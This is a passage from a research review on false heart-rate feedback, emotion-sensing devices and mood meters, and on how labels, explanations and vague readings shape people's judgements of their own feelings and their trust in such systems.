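Valins's successors have explained these effects in three ways. The simplest is that people infer how they feel partly from evidence about their bodies, much as they might judge a colleague's nerves from a trembling voice. Outside evidence can sway them because many people sense their own heart poorly. In *Effects of the Presentation of False Heart-Rate Feedback* (1999), 60 men counted their heartbeats after seeing fast, slow or no feedback. Those who had seen slow feedback counted less accurately, which suggests that they thought they were sensing their heartbeats but were partly guessing from what they believed their heart rate to be.

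If people are drawing inferences, they should react only to a signal they think comes from their own body. The results from Valins's control groups fit this prediction, as do those from the people who heard unrelated tones before a shock. Hirschman and Hawk also found support for it when they showed 48 women pictures of people who had died violently. The women found the pictures most unpleasant when the sounds they heard sped up and they believed the sounds were their own heartbeat. Valins's results for falling heart rates fit less well. If a faster heartbeat is evidence of attraction, a slower one should be evidence against it, but the men also found pictures more attractive when their heart seemed to slow. Perhaps they counted any change as a reaction. Inference also does not easily explain the men who kept their preferences after learning that the evidence was false.

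Valins's own idea of self-persuasion explains both results. He proposed that the signal directs attention, and people then search the picture for a reason to feel something. Either a rise or a fall in heart rate can start the search, and whatever the person finds remains after a debriefing. The search should also intensify any feeling the picture already tends to produce. Parkinson and Colgan, in *False autonomic feedback*, played people a tone that rose in pitch with half of a set of animal pictures, and described it either as their skin conductance or as a neutral sound. In general, the rising tone made pleasant animals seem more pleasant and unpleasant ones more unpleasant. A signal can sometimes direct attention even when people know it is meaningless. When Stern and colleagues repeated Valins's experiment, they told some men that the sounds were extraneous but asked them to listen anyway,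 and these men also gave higher ratings to slides with a rising rate.

Searching for a cause takes time, though. Beck, Elliott and colleagues (1988), in *False physiological feedback and emotion*, found the effect with only five seconds of feedback per slide, which earlier researchers had considered too short for such a search. It is also hard to see what reason a nervous speaker would find to be calm.

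The newest account, which is close to Barrett's view of emotion, comes from theories of interoception, the sensing of one's own body from within. In this account, the brain continually estimates the body's state by combining what it expects with what it senses, and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. The arithmetic is the same as for weighing a stress reading against one's own judgement, but the process isn't deliberate. Suppose someone's heart beats 70 times a minute, they sense this with a typical error of 20 beats, and they hear a false heartbeat of 100 that their brain treats as equally reliable. The combined estimate is 85. If they sensed their heart with a typical error of only 10 beats, the false sound would get a weight of 0.2 and the estimate would be 76. A person who seems to feel their heart speeding up before a shock may expect more pain, and expecting pain tends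 to make it worse.

Parrotta and colleagues tested a further consequence of this account. Because the heart normally slows when someone braces for pain, they predicted that hearing a fast heartbeat would slow the real one. It did, by a small margin (p = 0.046 against slow feedback). This does not fit well with the idea that fast sounds are simply exciting, since excitement should have sped the heart up. Two other studies had different results. Wang and colleagues gave eight students a vibration of 120 beats a minute during a maths test, and the students' heart rates averaged 84 with the vibration and 77 without it. Patchitt and colleagues found that fast and slow pulses both slowed the heart slightly. The situations differ, and if the account is flexible enough to cover all three results, only the one its proponents predicted in advance gives it real support.

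Simple averaging also implies that slow heartbeats should have reduced the pain, but they did not. Parrotta and colleagues speculate that a slow heart is already the body's target as it braces, so hearing one gives the brain nothing to correct. This would not explain why slow pulses seemed to calm people before a speech.

The experiments with photographs fit the search for reasons best. The experiments with shocks and the raised edge fit either inference or prediction, which are hard to separate because both depend on people taking the signal for their own. Telling people beforehand that the heartbeat is false could help separate them. An effect based on inference should disappear once people know the evidence is worthless, but one based on prediction could persist, just as the lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

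### How large and reliable the effect is

A false signal that the heart is beating fast or speeding up probably makes people report stronger feelings, at least in a laboratory. Five repetitions of Valins's experiment in Sun and colleagues' review all found higher ratings when the false heart rate rose than when it stayed steady. *The effects of false heart rate feedback on attractiveness ratings* (Fuseda and Nagano, 2014), a more recent repetition, found no difference in ratings, but it is weak evidence because it had only eight participants.

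The size of the effect is much less certain. The pain experiment found a moderate effect of half a standard deviation, and the differences at the raised edge were large. But with 20 people in each group, an observed difference of 0.79 standard deviations is compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 0.15 to 1.4.

The published results may also overstate the effect. Most of the experiments Sun and colleagues review had 30 to 60 participants, and the reviewers rated only four of the 25 as good quality. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, an experiment comparing two groups of 20 would find a significant difference only about a third of the time. Designs in which each person rates many pictures are more likely to detect an effect. Still, when most small studies in a field find an effect, either the effect is large or some studies that didn't find one were never published.

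Valins and a colleague had reported that false heartbeats suggesting a lack of fear made people more willing to approach a snake. *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior* describes a partial replication that added an untreated group and a group led to believe that snakes did affect them. The groups did not differ significantly on any measure of fear. In a forerunner of the raised-edge experiment, Menyhart and Gleary had 54 students walk towards the edge of a flat roof 20 metres up while hearing a false heartbeat that sped up by a little or a lot. The size of the increase had a clear effect only in combination with the loudness of the heartbeat.

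Two studies from 2025 also found weak or uncertain effects. Patchitt and colleagues had 40 people rate the emotion in photographs of faces while a device on the hand pulsed 20% faster or slower than their heart. On average, the pulses made no significant difference to the ratings (p = 0.27). The researchers then looked at how ratings drifted within each 20-second block and found an effect that grew with exposure. However, it accounted for at most 5% of the variation, and pulses at the person's own average rate also produced a drift. Kim, Whitmore and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Emotional Effects of Enhanced Interoception via Heartbeat-Synchronized Haptic Feedback*, showed film clips to 30 people who felt their real heartbeat, a sham one or nothing. The real heartbeat seemed to soften the impact of frightening clips, but the result was not significant after correcting for the number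 of comparisons.

The vibrations in Kim and colleagues' study mainly changed people's arousal, and had much less effect on how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. *Probing the Interoceptive Network by Listening to Heartbeats* reports a similar pattern among 36 people, who felt more aroused after hearing accelerated heartbeats but not significantly more anxious. Unlike a heartbeat, the word "stressed" on a watch specifies which emotion the arousal belongs to, so its effect could be quite different in size and in kind.

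Most of these experiments also leave room for a demand effect. Beck and colleagues tested this directly by varying the instructions, the pictures and the supposed source of the signal, which in some versions was the participant's eyeblinks. In the last of their four experiments, the only people who showed the effect were those who said they were supposed to rate the slides with feedback higher. This is the most damaging result for this line of research, but people who really did find those slides more attractive might, when asked, have concluded that the experimenter was looking for higher ratings. Demand is a poor explanation for the results of the disguised interview weeks after Valins's experiment. It is also a poor explanation for the Doppel wearers' lower skin conductance, since few people can deliberately sweat less.

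## A mood meter that responded at random

In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) tested whether people notice that a device isn't measuring anything, whereas the false heartbeat experiments tested whether a false signal changes how people feel. They built a web page, the E-meter, with a text box and a gauge. On the page, they asked people to choose three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally, and to write a paragraph about how and why each one had. They told people that an algorithm assessed how positive or negative their writing was, and that the gauge showed the result.

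The gauge moved at random, going up or down by a small amount each time someone typed a word of more than four letters. Because it ignored short words, it seemed to be skipping uninformative ones such as "the" and "of". The movements were also slightly biased in one direction, so the gauge drifted slowly towards positive or negative, whatever the person was writing about.

Twelve people took part. The first four were contacts of the researchers, who revised the page after each one to fix the flaws that person had exposed. The other eight were volunteers from Reddit. On a scale from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate), their median rating of the gauge was 5, or "slightly accurate". Nearly twice as many people rated it accurate as inaccurate.

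These ratings are less surprising than they seem, because a gauge that drifts at random will end up on the correct side for about half the people who write something clearly happy or sad. Someone who has used it once has no obvious reason to doubt a correct reading. With 12 people, a split of nearly two to one could easily arise by chance even if the true split were even. The participants' written comments are more informative because they show how people explained away readings that didn't fit.

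### Testing, excusing and deferring

Many participants tested the gauge as they wrote. One typed "father" and then "trust", saw the gauge rise both times, and concluded that it had recognised both as good things. A random gauge often passes this test. If each word is equally likely to move it up or down, it will rise for two positive words in a row a quarter of the time. If it is drifting upwards and rises for 60% of words, it will do so more than a third of the time. Typing the same word five times is a better test, since a gauge that is equally likely to rise or fall has only a 1 in 16 chance of moving the same way every time.

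Some tests were almost impossible for the gauge to fail. Another participant added a few positive words to the end of a very negative paragraph and found it "somewhat impressive" that the gauge did not respond, though a rise could also have counted in its favour. Springer and colleagues attribute such conclusions partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The page had told people that an algorithm was reading their text, and they mostly looked for signs that this was true.

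When the meter was plainly wrong, some people made excuses for it. One wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with". Another first called it somewhat inaccurate because one of their three events had been negative, but settled on "rather accurate" after noting that the other two were very positive.

Three people wrote as if the gauge could detect their real mood behind their words. One thought it had rated their text as more negative than it was. "Strictly from the writing", they said, it should have shown something close to neutral, but they added that the week had been emotionally hard and that they had mostly listed minor problems. Another rated the gauge "accurate" because they weren't in a great mood, although it had gone "all the way bad" and one of their three memories was pleasant. Both people already felt low, so the gauge may have matched their mood by luck. Their reasoning is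 dangerous because it treats an error about the text as a discovery about the writer, which makes it impossible for them to catch the gauge making a mistake.

Springer and colleagues say their pilot of 12 people was far too small to reliably estimate how many people would trust such a gauge. It also did not measure whether the gauge changed anyone's mood. A larger study could test this by randomly assigning people to a rising or falling gauge.

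### A version that read the words

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, tested an E-meter that did analyse the text. They trained a linear model on 6,249 short diary entries from 164 people who had also rated their mood. The model gives a positive or negative weight to each of the 600 words that best predicted mood, and adds up the weights of the words a person types:

predicted mood = starting value + sum of the word weights

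A strongly negative word such as "angry" can cancel out several mildly positive ones. But the model doesn't account for context, so it counts "thrilled" as a positive word even in "I was not thrilled".

On diary entries not used in training, the model had an R² of 0.25, meaning it accounted for a quarter of the variation in people's mood ratings. Its predictions were off by about 16 points out of 100 on average. An R² of 0.25 implies a typical error about 87% (√0.75) as large as that from always guessing the average mood, so the model was only slightly better than that guess.

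Springer and Whittaker recruited 100 people online and excluded 26 because of their answers to open-ended questions. The remaining 74 wrote about an emotional experience twice, once with each of two versions of the E-meter. One version showed only the gauge, while the other also coloured each word by its contribution, with green for positive and orange or red for negative. Both used the same model, so they were equally accurate.

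Before trying either version, participants watched animations of both responding to Latin filler text and predicted how accurate each would be for them. The average prediction was 4.24 for the plain gauge and 4.57 for the coloured words. The difference is small, and the published significance test is internally inconsistent, so it may be due to chance. One participant felt more confident in "knowing exactly how it comes up with its answers", although nobody had yet seen the system respond to a sentence they understood.

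Any advantage disappeared with use. Afterwards, 37 people preferred the coloured words and 37 preferred the plain gauge, and trust did not differ between the two versions. The median accuracy rating was "slightly accurate", the same as for the random gauge. The comparison is loose because the two studies had different participants and writing tasks, but it suggests that people's ratings after a single session are a poor guide to whether a system works.

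Thirteen participants said they preferred the plain gauge because the colours were distracting, though a questionnaire on mental workload found no difference between the versions. Others had noticed errors in the coloured version that the plain gauge hid. One person had expressed their most negative thought with the word "isolated", which the coloured version marked as unimportant. About nine people, or 24% of those who preferred the plain gauge, thought it understood the context of their writing, which it did not. With less information about how the gauge worked, they overestimated what it could do.

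### What the colours did to accuracy ratings

A second experiment in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) randomly assigned 41 people to one version or the other. Participants rated, on 7-point scales, how positive their writing was and how positive the gauge's reading of it was. The difference between the two ratings measures how inaccurate the gauge seemed to them.

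People with the plain gauge based their accuracy ratings almost entirely on this gap (r = −0.90). Among people who saw coloured words, the correlation was only −0.18 and not statistically significant. Writing V for the gap, the researchers' regression gives these equations:

plain gauge: accuracy rating = 6.99 − 1.74V

coloured words: accuracy rating = 5.59 − 0.68V

| Gap between the person's rating and the gauge | Predicted accuracy rating, plain gauge | Predicted accuracy rating, coloured words |
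|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The colours made people less impressed by the gauge when its reading matched how they felt and more forgiving when it did not. Someone who was happy with the overall reading could see mistakes in it. In *What Are You Hiding?* (2018), a shorter paper on the same experiment, Springer and Whittaker quote a man who complained, "Family is bad for me but it was marked in green." The model had learned to associate "family" with good moods because that is the usual pattern, but it did not hold for him.

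The colours showed people who thought the gauge was wrong that its readings had a sensible basis. Springer and Whittaker also interviewed students as they used the system. One found the plain gauge inaccurate and impossible to interpret, but after seeing the colours could explain that it had rated "my best friend getting arrested" too positively because of the words "best friend". Another suspected that the plain gauge's movements were a "whole fake fluctuation", even though the meter was working. Most participants in the earlier study had accepted a meter that responded at random.

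Whether the colours improved people's judgement depends on what they were judging. People with the plain gauge were right to rely on the gap if they were rating the accuracy of that particular reading, but they relied on it too much if they were rating the system in general. Everyone used the same model, with the same average error, and one reading is weak evidence about it. Ratings that run from 7 down to below 2 after a single piece of writing are therefore too extreme in both directions. The colours gave people many small judgements to check, and their ratings moved closer together, as they should if people were learning about the same system. But the experiment can't show that the colours made people's ratings more accurate, because it had about 20 people in each group and didn't compare their ratings with the model's measured error.

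The gap is also a flawed measure because people rated their writing after seeing the gauge and may have adjusted their ratings towards it. Of the 41 people, 17 also said they had changed their writing to influence the gauge, which can make a person's text and its score agree without improving the model. However, those 17 did not rate the system as significantly more or less accurate than the others did.

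### Do explanations improve judgement or only raise trust?

Explaining a facial-expression system to its users had a much clearer effect on trust. In *I think you need help! Here's why*, Nahulanthran, Vered and colleagues (2024) had 20 people steer a dot through a maze of obstacles and moving enemies while a camera watched their faces. If the system mostly detected negative emotions or surprise over two seconds, it offered a hint about the enemies' next moves. Half the participants first watched a five-minute video about which emotions triggered hints and which facial movements the system used to identify them. During the game, this group could also check which emotion the system had detected and why.

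These people triggered an average of 2.76 hints per game, compared with 0.66 for the others, and accepted more of the hints they were offered. They also scored 1.29 standard deviations higher on a trust questionnaire. All ten could name emotions that triggered a hint, but nine of the ten in the other group had at least some wrong ideas about what would trigger one, such as looking thoughtful.

The explanation clearly helped people understand which face to make to get a hint. They did not have to judge whether the system had correctly recognised what they felt, and someone who pulls an angry face to get help is not necessarily angry. Some of the extra trust was reasonable, because the system had become more useful to people who could control it. But the emotion detector was equally accurate for both groups, and the study did not test whether either group's trust matched that accuracy, so the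 explanation may have raised trust that was too low, or made it too high. Nahulanthran and colleagues warn about over-reliance and call for research on whether explanations produce an appropriate level of trust.

This gap is common. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that much research measures only how much people say they trust a system overall, not whether their trust is calibrated, meaning that it follows what the system can do. To test calibration, researchers have to vary a system's reliability or compare people's judgements with its behaviour.

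Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, did both, using a program that works much like the E-meter. It adds up scores for individual words to classify a sentence as positive or negative, and it also handles negation poorly. Two hundred people studied 20 examples of its classifications and then predicted how it would classify new sentences. Some saw the examples explained with shading on the important words or with bar charts. Others saw no explanation, and for some of these people the researchers added random noise to the word scores.

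The noise made people worse at predicting the program's decisions, but they did not find it any less predictable. The examples even included two repeated sentences, so they could have caught the inconsistency. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own sense of whether a sentence was positive and mistook this for knowledge of the program. The same may have happened to the person who typed "father" into the random E-meter, since they already knew which way a good meter should move.

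Explanations changed how predictable people found the program, but did not significantly affect how well they predicted it. People who trusted the program more made worse predictions. Those who saw shaded words, the closest equivalent of the E-meter's colours, trusted it less than those who saw no explanation. With only 25 people in each condition, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The shading was also less informative than the E-meter's colours because it showed only how important a word was, not whether it counted as positive or negative.

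Explanations can therefore raise or lower trust without making it more accurate. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that in some experiments people treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, and that in one neuroradiology study detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites evidence of the opposite effect, in which explanations that mean little to users make them underestimate a system's accuracy. In both cases, people are judging how convincing the explanation looks. With an emotion label, it would be more useful to tell users how often the system has been wrong for people like them, because the reliance formula uses that error rate.

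### Why vague statements seem accurate

Errors are harder to spot in a written description than on a gauge, which is clearly wrong if it swings to "positive" while someone describes a funeral. Warshaw, Matthews and colleagues (2015), in *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?*, studied KnowMe, a program that inferred people's personality and values from their social media posts. According to Good Times' *You Are What You Post*, the participants were 18 volunteers from a business in the San Francisco Bay Area, who saw their profiles in an iPad app and then discussed them in interviews.

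People found their KnowMe profiles "creepily accurate" and felt unqualified to change them significantly, because they regarded the algorithm as an expert. Springer and colleagues report that people hesitated to correct a profile even when they disagreed with it, and quote one who said, "that's who the system says I am". KnowMe was a working system, so some of this praise may have been deserved. But people also agree with profiles that have nothing to do with them, so their agreement is weak evidence that a profile is accurate.

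Psychologists call this the Forer effect, or the Barnum effect. In 1949 the American psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students identical personality sketches. The students thought the sketches had been written for them individually and rated them as highly accurate. A statement such as "you are sometimes unsure of yourself" seems personal because readers think of a time when it was true of them. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) uses the effect to help explain why people on Chinese social media describe fortunes told by the chatbot DeepSeek as "scarily" accurate. It adds that people are more likely to post about an amazing success than a dull failure, which leads new users to expect accuracy.

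The same effect can make an emotion label seem accurate. Suppose someone has a stressful moment on 80% of days, and an app tells them every evening that they had some stress that day. The app is right four times out of five without measuring anything. To be informative, it would have to give that message more often on days with stress than on days without. The user is unlikely to check this, because the many correct messages are easier to notice than the lack of difference between those days. Diary tools built on language models have even more opportunity to make vague statements, since they describe feelings in whole sentences.

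Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, tested how believable generic statements are when they seem to come from an AI. Their 238 participants gave their birth details, took a short personality test and played a ten-round investment game. Each then received three predictions about their future investing, supposedly based on astrology, their personality and an AI's analysis. The researchers had prepared the predictions in advance. Half the participants, chosen at random, read that they were rational investors with a good grasp of their emotions, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would earn below-average returns.

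Women with a bachelor's degree, the reference group in the analysis, gave the flattering AI prediction an estimated 5.10 out of 7 for validity. The astrological version scored 0.66 points lower, although the published examples of the two differ only in their introductions and named sources. The personality version scored about the same as the AI one. People also rated the predictions higher for being personal than for being valid, even though nothing in them was personal.

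People who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI one, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that belief in AI resembles superstition. A simpler explanation for at least part of this link is that the three predictions made nearly the same claim, so someone who sees themselves as a rational investor has reason to agree with all of them. A separate questionnaire on paranormal beliefs provides better evidence for the resemblance. People who scored higher on it found the AI prediction more valid, by 0.02 points for each point on the questionnaire, or about 1.6 points between the lowest and highest scorers. Analytic thinkers were not significantly more sceptical than others.

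But people who received unflattering predictions rated them 1.19 points lower for validity than people who received flattering ones. That puts the unflattering AI predictions at about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale. The statements were equally baseless in both groups, so people were apparently judging them partly by whether they liked them. If emotion labels work the same way, a person will question "irritable" more readily than "calm", even when the sensor is equally reliable for both.

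## The same skin signal described as engagement or as stress

A rise in skin conductance is a sign of arousal, which a designer can label as engagement or as stress. In *On Being Told How We Feel*, Hollis, Pekurovsky and colleagues (2018) directly tested whether the choice of label changes how people judge their own emotions.

The researchers first surveyed 188 people about what they would want technology to track automatically. Interest in tracking stress and emotions was strong, and many respondents expected such a system to measure their emotional experience objectively. Hollis's doctoral dissertation, *On Being ‘Fitter, Happier, and More Productive’* (2018), gives more of the results. Respondents chose up to three kinds of data from a list of 14 and gave their main reason for each. Those who wanted to track calories or their use of time mostly hoped to reach a goal or improve (63% and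 79%). The most common reasons for tracking emotions or stress were to understand oneself and to see how these states related to other things (63% and 42%). One person wrote, "Sometimes i cannot tell even my own emotions."

That is a sensible reason to want a sensor, because in the reliance formula someone who reads their own feelings poorly has a large s and should give an accurate device more weight. But it is also a risky one, because they have less to check the device against and so are less likely to notice if it is inaccurate.

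### One signal, three descriptions

In the experiment, 64 participants worked on abstract reasoning problems while holding the Pip, a commercial skin sensor, between thumb and forefinger. A wristband vibrated when their skin conductance rose. The researchers varied only what they told people about the system. They said it detected when people were "alert and engaged" in one condition and "stressed" in another, and they offered no interpretation in the third.

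Describing the skin signal as engagement or as stress significantly influenced how people judged their own emotions. Participants reported strategies for testing the system but still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked. One person said it "could tell me about an emotion I don't know that I am feeling".

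The design is strong because all three groups received the same kind of signal. In the Eindhoven experiment, people who saw their heart rate could have learned something from it that people without a display did not know. Here, everyone could tell from the vibrations when their arousal rose, so that information cannot explain a difference between the groups. The researchers had chosen the word in advance, so people could not learn anything about their own state from it. As with false feedback, a difference in average ratings between otherwise similar groups therefore has to come from suggestion.

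The group given no interpretation lets researchers tell which of the two words has an effect. If people rated their tension at 5 out of 7 after reading "stressed", but at 4 after reading either "engaged" or nothing, then only "stressed" would be having an effect, by making people more tense. A designer could avoid that harm by leaving the signal unnamed. If people instead gave a 5 after reading either "stressed" or nothing, and a 4 after reading "engaged", then "engaged" would be making them calmer, and leaving the signal unnamed would lose that benefit.

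Participants' tests could not have shown whether the label "engagement" or "stress" was right. Someone can check a skin sensor by thinking of something embarrassing and waiting for the vibration. If it comes, that is fair evidence that the sensor responds to arousal, but the result would have been the same under the other label. The random mood meter passed people's tests only by luck, whereas a skin sensor passes because it works, which makes it easy to trust the label as well. The people who thought the system had privileged information were half right, since it did measure changes in sweating that they might not have felt, but the researchers supplied the label.

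### What the experiment cannot exclude

Telling people that a device detects stress and then asking about their emotions also strongly hints at what the researchers expect. Each group received a different hint, so a demand effect would produce the same pattern as a real change in feeling. The participants who said they had overridden their own judgement provide some evidence against this, because someone who only wants to please a researcher has no need to believe that the device knows better. But they gave that explanation to the same researchers, so they may have said it to please them too.

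Even a sincere answer may not reflect a change in feeling. A person can conclude "I must be stressed" while their body is as relaxed as before. On Ekman's account, that is a false belief, while on Barrett's it may be the beginning of stress. Measuring changes in how much people sweat would help to show whether their feelings had changed.

Because the band responds to a real skin signal, if people who read "stressed" worry each time it vibrates, they may sweat more and so receive more vibrations. The groups would then differ in how often they received feedback as well as in what it was called. That would be evidence that the word affected people's bodies, but it would make its effect on their ratings harder to isolate. Researchers can check for this by comparing how often the band vibrated in each group.

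The experiment was also small, with about 21 people for each description. At that size, a simple comparison of two groups gives a significant result only if the groups' averages differ by about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so significant differences tend to overstate the true ones.

### Changing the purpose but keeping the word "stress"

Hollis later ran a larger experiment with similar equipment, in which everyone learned that the vibrations meant stress. The 139 students in the analysis answered 20 maths problems from practice university entrance exams. Beforehand, each student read one of four descriptions of the system. One group read that it would help them reduce stress. A second read the same, plus instructions to breathe slowly at each vibration. A third read that feeling stressed was fine and that the system would help them learn about themselves. The fourth read nothing about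 the system's purpose.

Hollis expected that trying to reduce stress would increase it, because people who notice they are failing to relax may become more tense. Students rated their anxiety before and after the test on a scale from 10 to 40, and their stress during the test on a scale from 4 to 20.

| Purpose of the system | Average anxiety before | Average anxiety after | Average stress during the test |
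|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce stress | 19.7 | 25.5 | 15.5 |
| Reduce stress by breathing slowly | 19.8 | 24.5 | 15.4 |
| Learn about oneself | 18.8 | 25.5 | 15.5 |
| None given | 20.3 | 24.7 | 15.7 |

Anxiety rose in all four groups, by amounts that did not differ significantly (p = 0.245). Stress ratings were almost identical across the groups (p = 0.979). Students also noticed similar numbers of vibrations in each group (p = 0.764), so the feedback seems to have been comparable. Hollis had chosen the sample size to detect a difference in anxiety of about 0.7 standard deviations, and the experiment could easily have missed a smaller one.

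Hollis concludes that people defer to these systems about what they feel but decide for themselves what to do with the information. The two experiments fit that reading, but they also used different tasks. Hollis switched from abstract reasoning to maths because students found maths harder. Someone struggling through a maths exam probably has little doubt that they are stressed, whereas someone doing a milder puzzle may be unsure what their arousal means and so be more easily swayed by a label. Separating these explanations would require testing both "engaged" and "stressed" on each task.

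The descriptions of the system's purpose did affect how students felt about using it. Those who had read that it was for learning about themselves felt more successful than those who had read that it was for reducing stress. The four groups also differed in how much they wanted to see their data (p = 0.034), though nearly everyone looked at it when they had the chance. Students also interpreted the same vibration differently. One took it as a reminder to "chill out and breathe", while another found it patronising and took it as a reminder of doing badly. A designer's choice of words therefore only partly determines how users interpret the feedback.

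### What people think a sensor can know

People's existing beliefs about sensors may explain why a short description is enough to sway them. Merrill and colleagues, in *Sensing is Believing*, asked 100 online workers and 100 people in a long-term self-tracking study to rank sensors by how likely each was to reveal what a person is thinking and feeling. When people had no information about a technology, they relied on what they already believed about the body, and their rankings did not always match what the sensors can do. Someone who thinks of the heart as the seat of emotion might expect a pulse reading to reveal a lot about feelings. Few people have firm beliefs about the electrical properties of their skin, so they may have little basis for doubting a description of a skin sensor.

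Some of these beliefs come from advertising. Howell, Chuang and colleagues (2018) collected companies' promises about such devices in *Emotional Biosensing*. Microsoft advertised that its Band "can know me better than I know myself", and the makers of a wristband called Feel described it as the world's first emotion sensor. Howell and colleagues recommend more humility in these claims and object that a fixed set of categories, or a single mood score from 0 to 100, removes the context that gives a feeling its meaning.

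People may trust a display of their feelings even when it shows only a colour and names no emotion. MoodLight, a lamp that Snyder and colleagues described in 2015, shone blue, purple or red depending on the combined skin conductance of two people. *Tensions of Data-Driven Reflection* (Howell, Devendorf and colleagues, 2018) reports that Snyder and colleagues were surprised that no participant questioned whether the lights accurately represented their internal state. The participants had good reason to question it, because a combined signal cannot show what either person feels. A calm person sitting with an agitated one sees the same colour as two people who are both slightly tense.

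This result prompted Howell's group to design a display that they hoped people would dismiss when it seemed wrong. They made Ripple, a shirt with three thin stripes on the sleeve that fade from grey to white when the wearer's skin conductance suddenly rises, and turn grey again one by one over about nine minutes. The shirt showed no words or numbers. Its software was deliberately crude, so exercise could set off the change, and the stripes responded to heat, so warm weather could too. Wearers could also trigger or cancel the change by squeezing a button.

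Seventeen people wore Ripple for between 8 and 20 hours over two days, and they rarely questioned whether it reflected their feelings. Some enjoyed how it seemed to link body and emotion. Others began to worry about how much emotion they felt. The worry had a weak basis, because some people's skin responds less readily than others', and a shirt may stay grey only because its wearer sweats little. The study had no comparison group, and two days may be too short for people to become sceptical. Still, it suggests that people can trust a display to reflect their feelings even when it doesn't name an emotion.

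In *Biosignals as Social Cues*, pairs of friends wore Hint, an earlier T-shirt that changed colour as their skin conductance rose, and talked in their own words about what the changes meant. They interpreted the changes in many ways, linking a rise to both joy and embarrassment. This is a good use of an ambiguous signal, because friends can draw on what they have just said to each other, which the sensor does not measure. But people who are free to choose between joy and embarrassment can still overlook causes that aren't emotional, such as a hot room.

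Some people doubt that machines can read emotions. In *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*, Grill and Andalibi (2022) interviewed 13 social media users in the United States about software that infers feelings from posts. Some reasoned that it must be accurate because companies hold so much data, or because "our technology is smart enough". Others gave good reasons for doubt: people post only a small part of their lives, many photographs are a kind of personal branding, and humans often misread each other despite a lifetime of practice. The participants were mostly college-educated and were reacting to imagined scenarios, and a post is more obviously easy to fake than sweat is. Doubts expressed in an interview may also have little effect when a device vibrates in the middle of a task, since the people who tested the skin sensor still deferred to it.

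Several interviewees disliked the idea of accurate emotion recognition more than the idea of inaccurate recognition, which they felt they could ignore. One worried that when people trust a system that predicts their feelings fairly accurately, they will believe the prediction and then come to feel that way, making it a "self-fulfilling prophecy". The same interviewee thought the trouble starts when people have no idea how a system works and "just assume that smart people made a thing". Hollis and colleagues' experiment supports part of this worry, because a description the researchers had picked in advance was enough to change what people said about themselves.

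### Choosing the kinder word on purpose

Hollis and colleagues warn about the risks of trusting systems that seem to reveal hidden parts of the self, but they also propose that future systems could exploit the framing effect. For instance, a watch that detects rising arousal before an exam could describe it as alertness, which might make the wearer feel more ready.

A good argument for describing the signal as engagement is that designers have no neutral emotion word to use instead. "Stressed" goes as far beyond a skin reading as "engaged" does, and it may do more harm. Hollis cites a 2013 experiment by MacLean and colleagues in which people who received feedback about their stress reported more stress than people who received none. If one of two equally well-supported words makes people feel worse, it seems perverse to choose it.

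Research on reappraisal (reinterpreting a feeling or its cause) offers some support. In 2010, Jamieson and colleagues reported that students performed better on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, when they reappraised their arousal as useful. Hollis notes that describing arousal favourably or unfavourably before the maths section also led to different physiological responses. This suggests that a more favourable interpretation can change performance and physiological responses as well as how people say they feel.

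But reappraisal relies on a general claim, that a pounding heart can help people perform. They can look for evidence and decide whether it applies to them. When a watch displays "engaged", the word describes the wearer at that moment and appears to be a measurement. Many of the survey respondents would take it as an objective finding. The designer, even with good intentions, would then be steering them without their agreement, and the steering would work better the more they over-trusted the device.

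The favourable word can also mislead. Suppose someone is overworked, and their watch shows "engaged" every evening for three months. Each reading may correctly record high arousal, but the word could lead them to ignore exhaustion they would otherwise have acted on. Whoever chooses the word might not have the user's interests at heart, either. Howell and colleagues describe employers who track their staff to raise productivity, and such an employer has an obvious reason to prefer "engaged" to "stressed".

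Users seem wary of systems that hide negative information to improve their mood. Hollis interviewed 16 people after a three-week trial of a mood-tracking app in which they recorded their own feelings. None thought such a system should hide negative information, and 12 said it should present all information equally, whatever the effect on their mood. Seven did want it to aim to make users more positive, but one interviewee feared that a push towards positivity "could bias you against understanding your negative emotions". In the trial, a version of the app that encouraged positivity did not improve well-being compared with a version that encouraged self-knowledge, or with answering surveys alone. The app did not rename a sensor reading, so this is only indirect evidence about favourable labels, but it is a reason not to assume that they would help for long.

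Hollis and colleagues also suggest giving users a more active role in interpreting their emotions. A device could report that skin conductance has risen, state that it cannot tell stress from excitement, and ask the person which it was. It could add that arousal sometimes helps people perform, presenting this as a general fact rather than a reading of that person. The Ripple study suggests that ambiguity alone will not make people think critically, so the device would have to state its limits in words.

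An experiment could test whether this honest version would help as much. One group would see "engaged" presented as a reading, a second would see the plain signal with the general statement about arousal, and a third would see only the plain signal. If the second group did as well as the first, designers would not need to present their own choice of word as if it were a measurement.

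## Facial-expression readings given to visitors at the Munch Museum

A reading of how people felt earlier can also sway them. *Sensitive Pictures* (Benford, Sundnes Løvlie and colleagues, 2022) describes an emotional tour of the Munch Museum in Oslo that ended with a printed reading of each visitor's face. Several visitors read that they had been frustrated. They had not felt that way, but they then thought of a reason why it might be true.

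The tour ran for four days in August 2019, and the 132 people who finished it took an hour on average. On their phones, visitors picked an emotion such as love or fear, found the matching painting and listened to a dramatic story about it. They then described their feelings in their own words and set sliders for valence, arousal and how much in control they felt. After the last painting, they sat at a screen beside an old-fashioned telephone. The phone rang, and a recorded voice playing Edvard Munch asked them about the painting they had found most arousing. A camera filmed their faces during the call.

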